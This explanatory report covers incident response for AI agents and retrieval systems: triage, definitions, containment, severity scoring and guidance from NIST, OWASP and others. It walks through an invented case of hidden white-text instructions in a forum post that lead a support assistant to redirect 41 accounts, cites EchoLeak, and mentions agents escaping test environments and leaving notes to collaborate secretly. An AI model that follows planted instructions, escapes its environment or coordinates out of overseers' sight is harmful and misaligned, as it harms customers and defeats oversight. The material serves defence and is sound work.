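# Incident response for AI systems: triage, severity and playbooks for poisoned retrieval, compromised agents and unsafe tool actions

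## What counts as an AI incident and how incident response works

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, assessing, containing, investigating and recovering from harmful events in computer systems. Security teams developed it to deal with intruders, malicious software and stolen passwords. They now also apply it to systems built on language models, which generate text in reply to text. Many organisations have connected these systems to their documents, mailboxes and databases. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour, or an attack on it, causes or threatens more harm than the organisation accepts. The harm can come from a misleading answer. It can also come from an action, because many of these systems are agents, which carry out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool call is a request by a model to outside software, for example to send an email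 or change a database.

In an invented example, a furniture retailer runs a support assistant that answers customer emails. Before replying, the assistant searches the company's help articles and a public forum where customers post tips. It can also look up and edit customer records. Someone posts a forum reply about sofa legs and adds a paragraph below it in white text on a white background. The hidden paragraph says that support systems must change the contact address of any account under discussion to an address at an outside domain. Over a weekend, the assistant retrieves the post while handling 41 enquiries and changes 41 records. By Monday, password-reset emails for those accounts are going to a stranger. In the database log, the changes appear only as routine updates from the assistant's own account.

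In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them.

### The parts of the system

The team that opens the case on Monday has to establish what the assistant consisted of when it made each change. The model is the trained network that produces the text, and its exact version matters because an update can alter its behaviour overnight. The system prompt is the text that a developer places before every conversation. The retailer's might forbid address changes without a confirmation code, or might not mention them. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, fetches documents for the model to use in its answer. The retailer's assistant retrieves from two sources, of which only the forum is open to strangers.

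Memory is what the assistant stores in one session for use in later ones. If it saved the planted instruction as a note, deleting the forum post will not end the incident. The assistant's tools allow a bad output to change records, and its credentials (the keys and tokens that identify it to other software) determine how many records it can reach. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also includes the scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's input and passes on its tool calls, which can fail like any other code.

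The team needs a record of what the agent did, as well as the list of parts in its design documents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to set out what a report on an attacked agent should contain. It separates the tools an agent could use from those it did use, and the autonomy its designers allowed from the autonomy it exercised. It also calls for recording the identity behind each tool call, since an agent may act with a particular employee's permissions or under its own account.

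The parts of an AI system often belong to different companies. Japan's AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical call centre in its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). An attacker plants an instruction in the FAQ database used by the call centre's assistant, which then begins telling everyone that returns are free. The model's developer reports that the model is working normally, and the firm that adapted it for call centres finds nothing wrong in its training logs. Both can be right, because the fault is in data that neither firm was examining. The company running the call centre ends up suspending the assistant.

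### The response cycle

Incident response usually follows a cycle that runs from preparation to learning from the incident. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known version. Its current edition organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk.

| Step | Framework function | At the retailer |
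|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Govern, Identify, Protect | List the assistant's parts, keep logs, settle who may switch off its tools |
| Detect and analyse | Detect (triage and root-cause work fall under Respond) | Connect complaints about password resets with the assistant's edits |
| Contain | Respond | Withdraw the assistant's permission to edit records |
| Eradicate | Respond | Remove the forum post, its copy in the search index and any note in memory |
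| Recover | Recover | Restore the 41 addresses, check them, give back the edit tool |
| Learn | Improvement, a category within Identify | Stop retrieving from the forum, or require approval for address changes |

Until 2025, NIST's incident response guide, dating from August 2012, showed the cycle as a circle of four phases. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) explain why this model no longer fits in the guide's third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61). In 2012 incidents were relatively rare and narrow, and were usually over in a day or two, so a separate team could handle each one and review it afterwards. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before sharing lessons. In the new model, Govern, Identify and Protect cover everyday risk management, Detect, Respond and Recover cover the response,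 and teams share lessons across all six functions at any time. For instance, the retailer's team should tell whoever runs the company's other assistants about the forum on Monday, before it has finished repairing the records.

The revision also dropped most of the practical detail. Nelson and colleagues judged that procedures change too often, and differ too much between organisations, for one fixed document to cover. A team facing an AI incident can get a structure from NIST but has to find procedures elsewhere. The AI Safety Institute, writing nine months later, still attributes the four phases to Revision 3. This does little harm, because Nelson and colleagues tell organisations to use whichever model suits them.

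Nelson and colleagues distinguish events, adverse events and incidents, which helps a team decide what it is dealing with. An event is any observable occurrence, such as one address change. An adverse event has a negative consequence, such as a customer locked out of an account. An incident exists once someone has checked the evidence against preset criteria and declared one. Triage is this first assessment of whether there is an incident, what type it is, how serious it is and who should handle it. It depends on the organisation having already settled ownership. Nelson and colleagues add that teams should not handle incidents in order of arrival, because they never have enough people to treat them all equally.

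### Four definitions and what they leave out

Triage depends on the definition of an incident, and published definitions disagree. The one in US federal law, which Nelson and colleagues adopt, covers an occurrence that "actually or imminently jeopardizes, without lawful authority" the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, as well as violations of law or security policy. The phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply when an agent makes a mistake, since the retailer did authorise its assistant to edit records.

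The AI Safety Institute defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system departs from ethical norms or safety standards in ways that are unexpected and exceed the risk that society or the organisation tolerates. It adds that many of these events first look like ordinary cybersecurity incidents, and that only analysis of the cause points to AI. The definition covers an agent that errs without an attacker involved, but not the theft of a model or its logs, because the system behaves normally during the theft. It is also hard to apply in an organisation that has never decided how much risk it tolerates.

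*When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, defines an AI security incident as harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability caused by an AI-specific attack of a kind "not identifiable with traditional security systems". Taken literally, the last condition excludes a prompt injection that triggers an ordinary security alarm, yet the AI Safety Institute expects such alarms to reveal many cases. Organisations that adopt the definition would do well to leave that condition out.

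The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of legally protected rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*). If the harm is only plausible, the event is an AI hazard. According to *Name it to tame it*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, the wording came from more than 18 months of discussion among experts and policymakers who wanted regulators in different countries to count the same things.

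Applied to variations on the retailer's weekend, the wording of the four gives roughly these results:

| Event | Jeopardy without authority (US law) | Behaviour beyond accepted risk (Japan) | Loss through AI-specific attack (Cloud Security Alliance article) | Actual harm (OECD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post leads to 41 changed records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, as harm to property or a breach of rights |
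| Assistant deletes records by mistake, no attacker | Unclear, unless it broke a policy | Yes | No | Depends on what customers lost |
| Assistant follows the post but the database rejects the change | Yes, as an imminent threat | Yes, if beyond tolerance | Arguable | No, a hazard |
| Assistant gives dangerous advice on wiring a lamp | Only if it broke a law or policy | Yes | No | Only if someone suffers harm |
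| Thief tricks an engineer out of a password and copies the chat logs | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |

For a responder, catching the injection before it alters a record, as happened with the rejected change, is the best result available, but the team still has to find and remove the post. The OECD's definition serves a different purpose and does not count this event as an incident. Perset and colleagues say their framework offers no guidance on corrective action, so the exclusion is a reason not to use the definition in a response plan rather than a flaw in the definition. Legal definitions of a serious incident, which trigger reporting duties, set yet another threshold.

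A response team can define AI incidents broadly. Microsoft argues in a post on its security blog that an unnecessary escalation does little harm while a late one can do a great deal, and Pustozerova and colleagues note that near misses are worth learning from. This is why the definition at the start includes the words "causes or threatens". There is a limit to how broad the definition should be, though. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, counts deepfakes and AI-written phishing as AI incidents. A faked video of the retailer's chief executive would need a response, but the retailer would have no AI system of its own to contain.

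### Content, agent or action

For systems that retrieve documents and call tools, one question sorts most incidents: was the content at fault, the agent, or only the action?

In poisoned retrieval, someone has planted or altered material in the sources a model retrieves from, which changes its answers or actions. Removing the material makes the system work properly again. A compromised agent is one whose instructions, memory, tools or credentials are under an outsider's influence, and cleaning up the documents does not fix it. An unsafe tool action is a harmful tool call made with valid permissions, with or without an attacker. For example, a customer might talk the assistant into a refund it should refuse, or the assistant might pick the wrong customer from a list. Pustozerova and colleagues mention the wrong tool, wrong arguments and a wrong sequence of calls as separate ways this can happen.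 They also point out that an agent may faithfully carry out a dangerous instruction from a trusted, logged-in user, and that whether this is a security incident depends on which threats the organisation set out to guard against.

The database log can't show which type of incident occurred, because an address change looks identical in all of these cases. The retailer's incident began as poisoned retrieval. If the assistant saved the planted paragraph to memory, the assistant is also a compromised agent, and a sign of this will be address changes that continue after the forum post is gone. The first label is therefore provisional. When there is little evidence, it is safer to assume a compromised agent, because the team will then check memory and credentials as well as documents.

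### What carries over from ordinary response

Microsoft lists clear command, containment before full investigation, early escalation and candid communication as incident response practices that need no change for AI systems. Containment does need some care, though. The Coalition for Secure AI advises taking forensic copies first, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the manipulated text in an agent's working context may exist only briefly. Restarting the retailer's assistant could therefore erase evidence while stopping the harm. Withdrawing its permission to edit records also stops the harm but leaves the evidence intact.

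Conventional security monitoring can miss attacks on AI systems because an attacker can use text alone, without malware, a stolen password or a network intrusion. Meghnagi and colleagues observe that when someone manipulates a chatbot into revealing another customer's data, the network logs it as another successful request. Some harms also fall outside confidentiality, integrity and availability, such as dangerous instructions or abuse aimed at a particular group. Microsoft warns that if a triage form has no categories for these harms, responders will file them under "other", where nobody will notice a pattern.

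The same input may also produce different outputs. A language model usually samples each word from a range of probable ones, so the same planted post may work in one session and fail in the next. Meghnagi and colleagues conclude that investigators should reconstruct events from logs and not rely on running the system again. Ezell and colleagues see a use for re-running it, and want developers to keep the model version and the settings that control its randomness so that investigators can try. The two positions are compatible, since investigators can use the log to establish what happened on Saturday night and repeated runs to estimate how often it would happen again. Ordinary investigators also work largely from logs, so Microsoft somewhat overstates the contrast when it describes ordinary incidents as ones in which the same input always gives the same bad output. In most deployed language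 models, the documents, memory and outside services change from day to day but the trained network stays fixed between releases, although the AI Safety Institute describes AI as updating itself during operation.

An AI incident also doesn't always have a single cause. Ezell and colleagues examined EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. They identified a filter that missed the instructions, a mailbox that accepted text from strangers, and a model that either failed to distinguish the instructions from a user's request or followed them anyway. Fixing any one of these might have blocked the attack, but the others would have remained.

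This makes a repair hard to verify. Suppose the planted post succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts and the retailer's fix does nothing. If attempts are independent, ten test runs will all come out clean with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The team would need 59 runs to bring that probability below 5 per cent, and those would cover only one wording of the attack. Microsoft therefore follows each stage of a repair with a watch period under varied conditions. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend re-running the same set of hostile and ordinary requests after every fix, because a stricter system prompt that blocks the forum post may also stop the assistant from changing the address of a customer who really has moved.

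## What published guidance asks organisations to prepare

The retailer's team can withdraw a permission only if someone has the authority to do it and knows which permission to withdraw. Since July 2025, several bodies have published advice on settling these matters before an incident. They broadly agree that an organisation should name an owner for each AI system and list what the system can reach. They disagree about which events the plan should cover, and they don't specify who may make an expensive decision outside working hours.

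### Who wrote the guidance

OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit whose volunteers write free security guides, published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* in July 2025. The guide includes a severity matrix. The Coalition for Secure AI published its framework in October 2025. Its members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have seen more AI incidents than most of their customers but also sell many of the systems the framework covers. Microsoft published its own blog posts and a readiness pattern in 2026. This guidance comes from a company that runs AI products at very large scale and can change a model or the filters around it in ways that a company renting the model cannot.

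The US government's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for AI to be included in existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors, and gave NIST the lead (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*, NIST slides). In May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released joint advice on adopting agents (US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency [CISA], 2026). The version on the Canadian site, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), describes agents as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Changing a customer's contact address is repetitive and well defined, but it isn't low-risk when password resets go to that address, and an organisation could identify that risk before an incident occurs.

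CISA has also issued advice on attacks that intruders carry out with AI (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, December 2026). This is a different problem because the agent belongs to the attacker.

This guidance is all expert judgement. No published study appears to compare organisations that followed one of these documents with organisations that did not. Agreement among the documents is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors overlap and borrow from one another. Microsoft belongs to the Coalition for Secure AI, and the US agencies openly build on the NIST guide by Nelson and colleagues. Japan's AI Safety Institute is the most modest about its own work, and says its document is not a list of best practices. The safest advice to adopt is advice a team can check for itself; for example, a team can find out in an afternoon whether an off switch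 works.

### The ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. Three US agencies responded in October with ten voluntary practices. The document is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026); NSA is the National Security Agency. "Super intelligence" is simply the term the US government now prefers for AI, according to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The agencies group the practices into five stages:

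| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls and put them in place |
| | 2. Make the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity |
| | 4. Check and secure the monitors themselves |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence |
| | 6. Mitigate unwanted activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
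| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties |
| | 9. Notify the government |
| | 10. Share information with the public |

Under the first practice, the agencies tell developers to give an agent only the access its task requires, state the task's limits in its instructions, and route its network traffic through a monitored gateway. Developers should expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Developers should also write a control policy that matches defined scenarios to responses, use software to enforce it automatically, and build a way to terminate an agent quickly. The second practice includes drills, criteria for recognising incidents, a channel for outsiders to report problems, and severity scoring, although the agencies list severity scores among their areas for future work.

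Of these controls, a strict list of permitted network addresses would not have helped the retailer, because the assistant did its damage through a database it was supposed to use. Limiting the assistant's access might have prevented the incident, if anyone had asked whether a support assistant needs to edit contact addresses.

The document centres on a narrow definition of a control incident, which occurs when an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The agencies count an attacker's instructions as instructions, and say in a footnote that actions resulting from a prompt injection are not the primary cause of a control incident. The retailer's weekend incident therefore falls outside this definition, though it fits the federal definition of a cybersecurity incident. An agent deleting records against its operator's rules, with no attacker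 involved, could count as a control incident. The agencies say that an AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas an information system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, and that one event can be both. They also define near misses as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming control incidents.

In a press release four days after the document was published, NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. This description would cover the retailer's weekend incident, since nobody at the company wanted the addresses changed. NSA also urged every organisation that uses such systems to adopt the practices, but the document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, with only a note that the practices "may also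 apply" to deployers. The retailer can use parts of it, but needs another source for poisoned retrieval.

The advice on monitoring conflicts with what developers do. Johnson reports that the agencies caution against relying solely on other AI systems to watch an agent. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, had told Congress earlier that month that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors because testing produces too much data for people to read. Human review is more practical for a small deployer. One person could have looked at all 41 address changes in an hour. The agencies also recommend independent outside auditors. Critics cited by Johnson think that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms.

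### The complaint about victims

In a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed.

The agencies wrote the practices for the organisation running the agent, although the eighth covers coordination with affected parties and the second includes a reporting channel partly so that third parties can send in information. A company that finds someone else's agent on its servers will see an ordinary intrusion, and it cannot use the reporting channel until it knows whose agent it is. It may have to depend on the developer to notice the escape and get in touch, which the practices do not oblige the developer to do because they are voluntary.

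Potential victims need their own response plans. In its readiness self-check, SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company's response plan covers a breach of its systems by a vendor's internal test. The plan should set out whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. For the retailer, this might be a single page listing an emergency contact at each AI vendor and the records to demand, such as the times of the agent's activity, the credentials it used and the files it copied.

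### One commander and a named owner

An incident needs one person in charge, whom security teams call the incident commander. The commander decides what happens next, settles conflicting requests and records decisions. They should leave the technical work to others.

Each AI system also needs a named owner who knows what it is for and what would break if it stopped. The right owner may not be obvious. At the retailer, the support department asked for the assistant, an engineering team built it, the marketing department runs the forum it reads, and another company supplies the model. Each might reasonably think that someone else owns it. Naming one person for the assistant and another for each source it retrieves from removes the doubt. Nelson and colleagues also include system and data owners in the response, because they can say what should be restored first.

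The usual way to write this down is a table of who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each decision, often called a RACI table. The responsible person does the work. The accountable person has the final say and answers for the result, so each row should have only one. People in the third group give advice before the decision, and those in the fourth hear about it afterwards. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework has an example table that covers, among other things, who declares an incident and who takes a model offline. A version for the retailer could look like this:

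| Decision | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | On-call engineer | Incident commander | Assistant's owner | Legal, customer support |
| Withdraw one tool | On-call engineer | Incident commander, who has approved it in advance | Nobody | Assistant's owner |
| Take the assistant offline | On-call engineer | Incident commander | Assistant's owner, if awake | Head of sales, chief executive |
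| Remove a retrieval source | Search engineer | Owner of that source | Incident commander | Customer support |
| Put the assistant back in service | Engineering team | Chief operating officer | Incident commander, assistant's owner, legal | Customer support, sales |

OWASP sets out different team structures for companies of different sizes. Organisations need both approaches, because a table with nine job titles is useless to a company with four engineers, and a team chart doesn't show who may shut the system down. In a small company one name will appear in several columns, which is fine for most rows. In the last row, someone other than the engineer who built and repaired the assistant should decide on the restart, because that engineer is the person most likely to believe that it now works.

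### Switching off a sales agent at 3 a.m.

Suppose the retailer later also lets the assistant take orders, which earns $600 an hour in profit overnight. At 3 a.m. on a Sunday, the on-call engineer gets an alert that the assistant has changed 12 contact addresses in the past hour, when one or two would be normal. The cause could be an attack, or a student housing company updating its accounts before the start of term.

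Published guidance asks for both executive involvement and rapid shutdown, which can conflict. Nelson and colleagues say that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. Johnson reports that the US agencies want executives more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they know the risks. The same agencies also ask for controls that can terminate an agent rapidly, but an executive may not be available to weigh the risks when an incident happens overnight.

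If each hijacked account costs the retailer roughly $250, a real attack costs about 12 × $250 = $3,000 an hour. If *p* is the probability that the attack is real, shutting the assistant down is worth it when $3,000 × *p* is more than the $600 of lost profit, so *p* must be above 20 per cent. The engineer may not be that sure. But withdrawing only the permission to edit addresses leaves the assistant free to take orders and might cost $30 an hour in delayed requests, so it is worth doing whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. An alert of this kind easily justifies a probability that high.

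This is why the table treats the two actions differently. The engineer may withdraw a tool without asking anyone, and then wakes the commander. Taking the whole assistant offline is the commander's decision, but the engineer needs standing permission to do it alone if withdrawing the tool fails to stop the changes, or if neither the commander nor a deputy answers within, say, fifteen minutes. At $3,000 an hour, waiting until eight o'clock could cost $15,000, while shutting down the assistant unnecessarily would cost $3,000 in lost profit.

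Executives still exercise the authority that Nelson and colleagues describe, first when they approve these rules in advance and again at the restart, when there is time to explain the risks to them. An unnecessary shutdown loses a few hours' profit, but a careless restart can set off the incident again.

The calculation assumes that the retailer can price the harm. That doesn't work for dangerous advice or leaked medical records, so in those cases the engineer should be free to shut down first. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can only edit addresses. If someone else has the assistant's credentials, withdrawing one tool may not be enough. The figures do show the value of a fallback. If a plain order form could save two-thirds of the overnight sales, a shutdown would cost only $200 an hour and be worthwhile at a probability of about 7 per cent.

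None of this works unless the engineer can carry it out, so the on-call account needs the right permissions and someone has to have tested the switch. Where another company hosts the assistant, as in the Japanese call-centre example, the contract has to specify who may suspend it and how to reach them at night.

### The inventory

Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers during security incidents, names four things to prepare for each AI system. The table applies them to the retailer's assistant.

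| What to prepare | At the retailer | Use during an incident |
|---|---|---|
| A catalogue of non-human identities: service accounts, keys, delegation tokens and the trust between services | The assistant's database account, its search key and its email token | Shows which credential to revoke, and what else will stop working |
| A map of data flows, including retrieval sources | Forum and help articles into the assistant; edits out to customer records | Shows where bad content could have entered and where it could have gone |
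| A description of failure modes | One or two address changes an hour is normal; 12 is not | Helps separate an attack from a busy night |
| A containment decision tree | Withdraw the edit tool first, then the whole assistant | Saves the engineer from working it out at 3 a.m. |

A non-human identity is an account or key that software uses in place of a person's login. A delegation token is a credential that lets an agent act for a particular person. Responders can easily miss one because the log may show that person's name. Saul warns that behaviour that looks normal can conceal a compromise, as it did in the retailer's database log. The third row is therefore worth measuring in advance, because organisations can't measure normal behaviour once an attack has started.

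The map of data flows might have prevented the first incident, because it would have shown data passing from a public forum, through the assistant, to a tool that edits customer records.

Saul thinks teams respond well because they did this work in advance, not because they are faster than others. This is one practitioner's impression, though Saul's team sees many companies during serious incidents. Saul recommends one decision tree per system, based on two questions: what the team can isolate without breaking production, and what doing nothing costs. The $30, $600 and $3,000 in the example are answers to those questions.

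The US agencies also want developers to map the places where an agent could leave something behind for later, and the channels through which agents could communicate without permission. Johnson explains the concern as agents leaving notes for one another and collaborating in secret. Secret collaboration is unlikely with the retailer's assistant, but the same places matter after an injection because a planted instruction can survive in them. It could remain in the assistant's memory or in the free-text notes on a customer's record, which the assistant will read again the next time that customer writes.

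SANS also asks whether, during an incident, a company could switch to a model it controls if its usual provider refused to process files from the attack. Responders now use language models to read logs and malicious code, which a hosted model's safeguards may block. The inventory should therefore cover the responders' own tools as well as the system under investigation.

An inventory goes out of date every time someone connects a new tool. The simplest remedy is to keep any new tool or retrieval source from going live until its owner has added it to the inventory.

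### Repair in three stages

Microsoft divides the repair of an AI system into measures for the first hour, wider measures over the first day, and a fix at the source, and the team monitors the system after each stage. This approach suits systems whose faults are hard to diagnose, because the team can act before it fully understands the fault and then check whether the action worked.

In the first hour, the retailer would withdraw the permission to edit addresses and stop password resets to the outside domain. It should keep recording the edits that the assistant attempts and the database refuses. Without that record, the team would see no more changes and couldn't tell whether the assistant was still following the planted text. Later that day, the retailer would delete the forum post and its copy in the search index, clear any note in memory, and look for similar hidden text in other posts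 and in the sources that its other assistants read. Fixing the problem at its source takes longer. The retailer could strip invisible text from pages before indexing them, and have the database reject any address change that arrives without a confirmation code from the customer. Requiring the code is the stronger measure because it works even when the model follows planted text.

The assistant changed 41 addresses in roughly 60 hours, or about 0.68 an hour. If deleting the post had achieved nothing, and attempts continued at random at the same rate, the chance of a quiet first hour would be e^(−0.68), or about 51 per cent, so one quiet hour is weak evidence that the deletion worked. The team would need about 4.4 quiet hours to bring that chance below 5 per cent. If the clean-up had removed nine-tenths of the problem but left a copy of the post somewhere, it would need about 44. The real figure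 could be higher still, since enquiries don't arrive evenly and an attacker may post again. The team therefore can't wait for certainty after the first stage before starting the second, and the watch periods have to overlap with the work.

The Coalition for Secure AI would copy evidence before containing the harm, whereas Microsoft would contain the harm first. The US agencies' numbered list puts evidence collection before shutdown, but they tell organisations to apply all ten practices throughout an incident, so the numbering is not a strict sequence. The damage from delaying containment depends on how fast harm is occurring. At 12 address changes an hour, a ten-minute delay to copy evidence exposes two more customers. The retailer can avoid this by withdrawing the edit tool first, then copying the assistant's memory and working context, and only then restarting it.

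The seventh US practice, verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work, belongs at the end of Microsoft's third stage. The retailer could restore the assistant's edit tool with a person approving each change, and drop the approvals only after the assistant has gone a normal week, including the weekend, without attempting an edit that no customer requested.

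## How severity is scored when an agent can act

The 3 a.m. calculation weighed the consequences of a single decision. Responders don't have time to repeat it for every decision in an incident, so they use a severity rating to determine who joins, how soon the harm has to stop and whether to wake the chief executive. The rating also affects how much risk an engineer will take. According to PagerDuty's *Severity Levels*, a guide from a company that sells alerting software, teams can generally take riskier steps to resolve a more severe incident. If the rating is too low, the engineer may leave a dangerous agent running because shutting it down seems disproportionate.

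Conventional severity ratings are mostly based on harm that has already happened, such as stolen records or customers without service. An incident involving an agent is harder to rate because the agent may have done very little even though its permissions allowed much more.

### OWASP's five scores

OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) has responders score a declared incident from 1 (low) to 4 (critical) on each of five dimensions, and the highest score becomes the overall rating. The table shows invented scores on each dimension for the retailer's 41 changed addresses. They assume that the retailer treats any takeover of customer accounts as critical.

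| Dimension | At the retailer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI functionality and performance | The assistant serves most customers properly but obeys a stranger's text | 2 |
| Integrity and confidentiality of data and intellectual property | A stranger receives password resets for 41 accounts | 4 |
| Operational availability | The assistant never stops working | 1 |
| Reputation and finance | About $10,250, at $250 an account | 2 |
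| Remediation effort | A few days of repairs and calls to customers | 2 |
| Overall | The highest of the five | 4 |

OWASP's example deadlines for a critical incident are to start containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within 4 hours and restore the service within 8 hours. The team also tells executives immediately and might update them every hour. OWASP offers no evidence that teams can meet these deadlines, and some are more realistic than others. Fifteen minutes is plenty of time to withdraw a tool if someone has already tested the switch that disables it. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* sets a looser target of having at least one containment step that a team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident.

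The four-hour deadline is harder to meet. The retailer could delete the forum post in that time, but confirming that the deletion worked requires a watch period longer than four hours. Microsoft allows days or weeks for a fix at the source. The retailer could still meet the eight-hour deadline by bringing the assistant back without its edit tool, which would restore most of the service while the repair continues.

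None of the five dimensions is specifically for injury to people, although OWASP lists potential physical harm among the things to consider before declaring an incident and invites organisations to modify its method. A company whose assistant gives advice on wiring lamps should add a sixth dimension for injury, because otherwise a responder would have to record an electric shock under reputation and finance.

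### What an average can hide

CISA rates the incidents that organisations report to it with its National Cyber Incident Scoring System, which averages scores across eight categories instead of taking the highest. The categories are the effect on the victim's functions, the effect on its information, how recoverable the damage is, what activity responders have seen, where they saw it, who the attacker is, how far other sectors depend on the victim, and the potential impact. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, an agency receives a rating within an hour of reporting.

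The OSCE (the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe) describes the arithmetic. Each answer has a score *s* and each category a weight *w*, and the result is a weighted mean between 0 and 100:

(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₈s₈) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₈)

With equal weights, an incident that scores 100 in one category and 0 in the other seven gets 12.5.

The same thing happens with OWASP's scores. The average for the changed addresses is (2 + 4 + 1 + 2 + 2) ÷ 5 = 2.2, which rounds to medium. Suppose the assistant also becomes very slow on the day of a sale, and the retailer scores the slowdown 3, 1, 3, 3 and 2, for an average of 2.4. A team handling incidents in order of average score would fix the slowdown first, while a stranger continued to receive password resets at the changed addresses.

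Changing the weights doesn't solve this. The data dimension would need about 78 per cent of the total weight for the changed-addresses incident to average 3.5 and round up to critical. If the other four dimensions shared the rest equally, an incident that scored 4 for availability and 1 for everything else would average less than 1.2.

CISA uses an average because it compares incidents at many organisations to set national priorities, and a scale of 0 to 100 lets it order them more finely than four levels would. National schemes also measure different things from a company's scheme. According to OSCE's *Cyber Incident Classification*, 24 states assess an incident's effect on essential public services and 17 its effect on the population. A company can't simply copy the American weights either, because US-CERT's *NCISS Incident Scoring Demo* contains only notional ones and recommends that organisations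 set their own. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), the UK's Cyber Monitoring Centre ranks incidents from 1 to 5 to tell the public which threats matter most. It uses factors such as financial impact and the number of people affected, but a response team doesn't have those totals on the first morning of an incident.

The highest-score rule also has weaknesses. Scores of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 produce the same rating as five 4s, and one careless score can raise the whole rating. If responders overscore each dimension 10 per cent of the time, independently, at least one of the five scores will be too high in 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of incidents. Many of those errors won't change the highest score, but some will. The rule is still better than the average for a response team, because overrating an incident takes up some staff time, whereas customers can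 lose their accounts if an incident is underrated. The average remains useful for deciding which of two critical incidents to staff first. Two of CISA's categories, recoverability and potential impact, are also useful for scoring incidents involving agents.

### What delegated action adds

A delegated action is an action that an agent takes with permissions that a person or organisation gave it. Suppose the retailer introduces a second agent, which pays refunds. An accounts clerk notices that it has paid 40 customers $120 each for late delivery, although their orders arrived on time. The loss is $4,800, but the agent is allowed to pay up to $500 to each of the retailer's 60,000 customers, so it could have paid out $30 million, or 6,250 times as much.

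Meghnagi and colleagues advise organisations to base the severity rating on a model's potential access as well as its completed actions. Potential access, also called reach or blast radius, is everything an affected session could have read or changed, whether or not it did. To establish it, they ask which documents the session could retrieve, which tools the agent could use and which other systems trusted its output. OWASP's version includes the people and business decisions that a bad output influenced, but OWASP assesses blast radius in the response plan, after scoring severity. The Coalition for Secure AI lists blast radius beside severity as a separate part of triage. Including it in the rating makes more sense for an agent, because the rating sets the response deadline, which has to reflect what the agent could do next.

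Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* puts more weight on harm that has occurred. An agent that has harmed people or systems, or is doing so now, is P0, the most urgent class, with a response time of less than an hour. A successful prompt injection or a failed kill switch is P1, with a response time of up to four hours, because the harm is still potential. The examples of P0 include unauthorised financial transactions, with no minimum amount. Read literally, this would rank a mistaken $120 refund above an injected agent with access to $30 million. A failed kill switch is also in the wrong class, at least for an agent with access to money, because the failure removes the quickest way to limit further harm.

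Delegated actions differ in how easily they can be undone, as well as in reach. The retailer can restore an address from a backup, but it can't undo a stranger's reading of an email, and recovering 40 refunds means asking 40 customers to send money back. *The AI Incident Severity Taxonomy*, a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, separates reversible damage from compounding damage and counts damage as reversible if it stops when the team fixes the fault. This definition conflates stopping harm with undoing it. Removing the agent's payment tool stops the overpayments but doesn't recover the $4,800. A team needs to know whether the harm is continuing, which determines how urgently it must act, and whether the harm can be undone, which determines how much it can risk waiting to see what happens.

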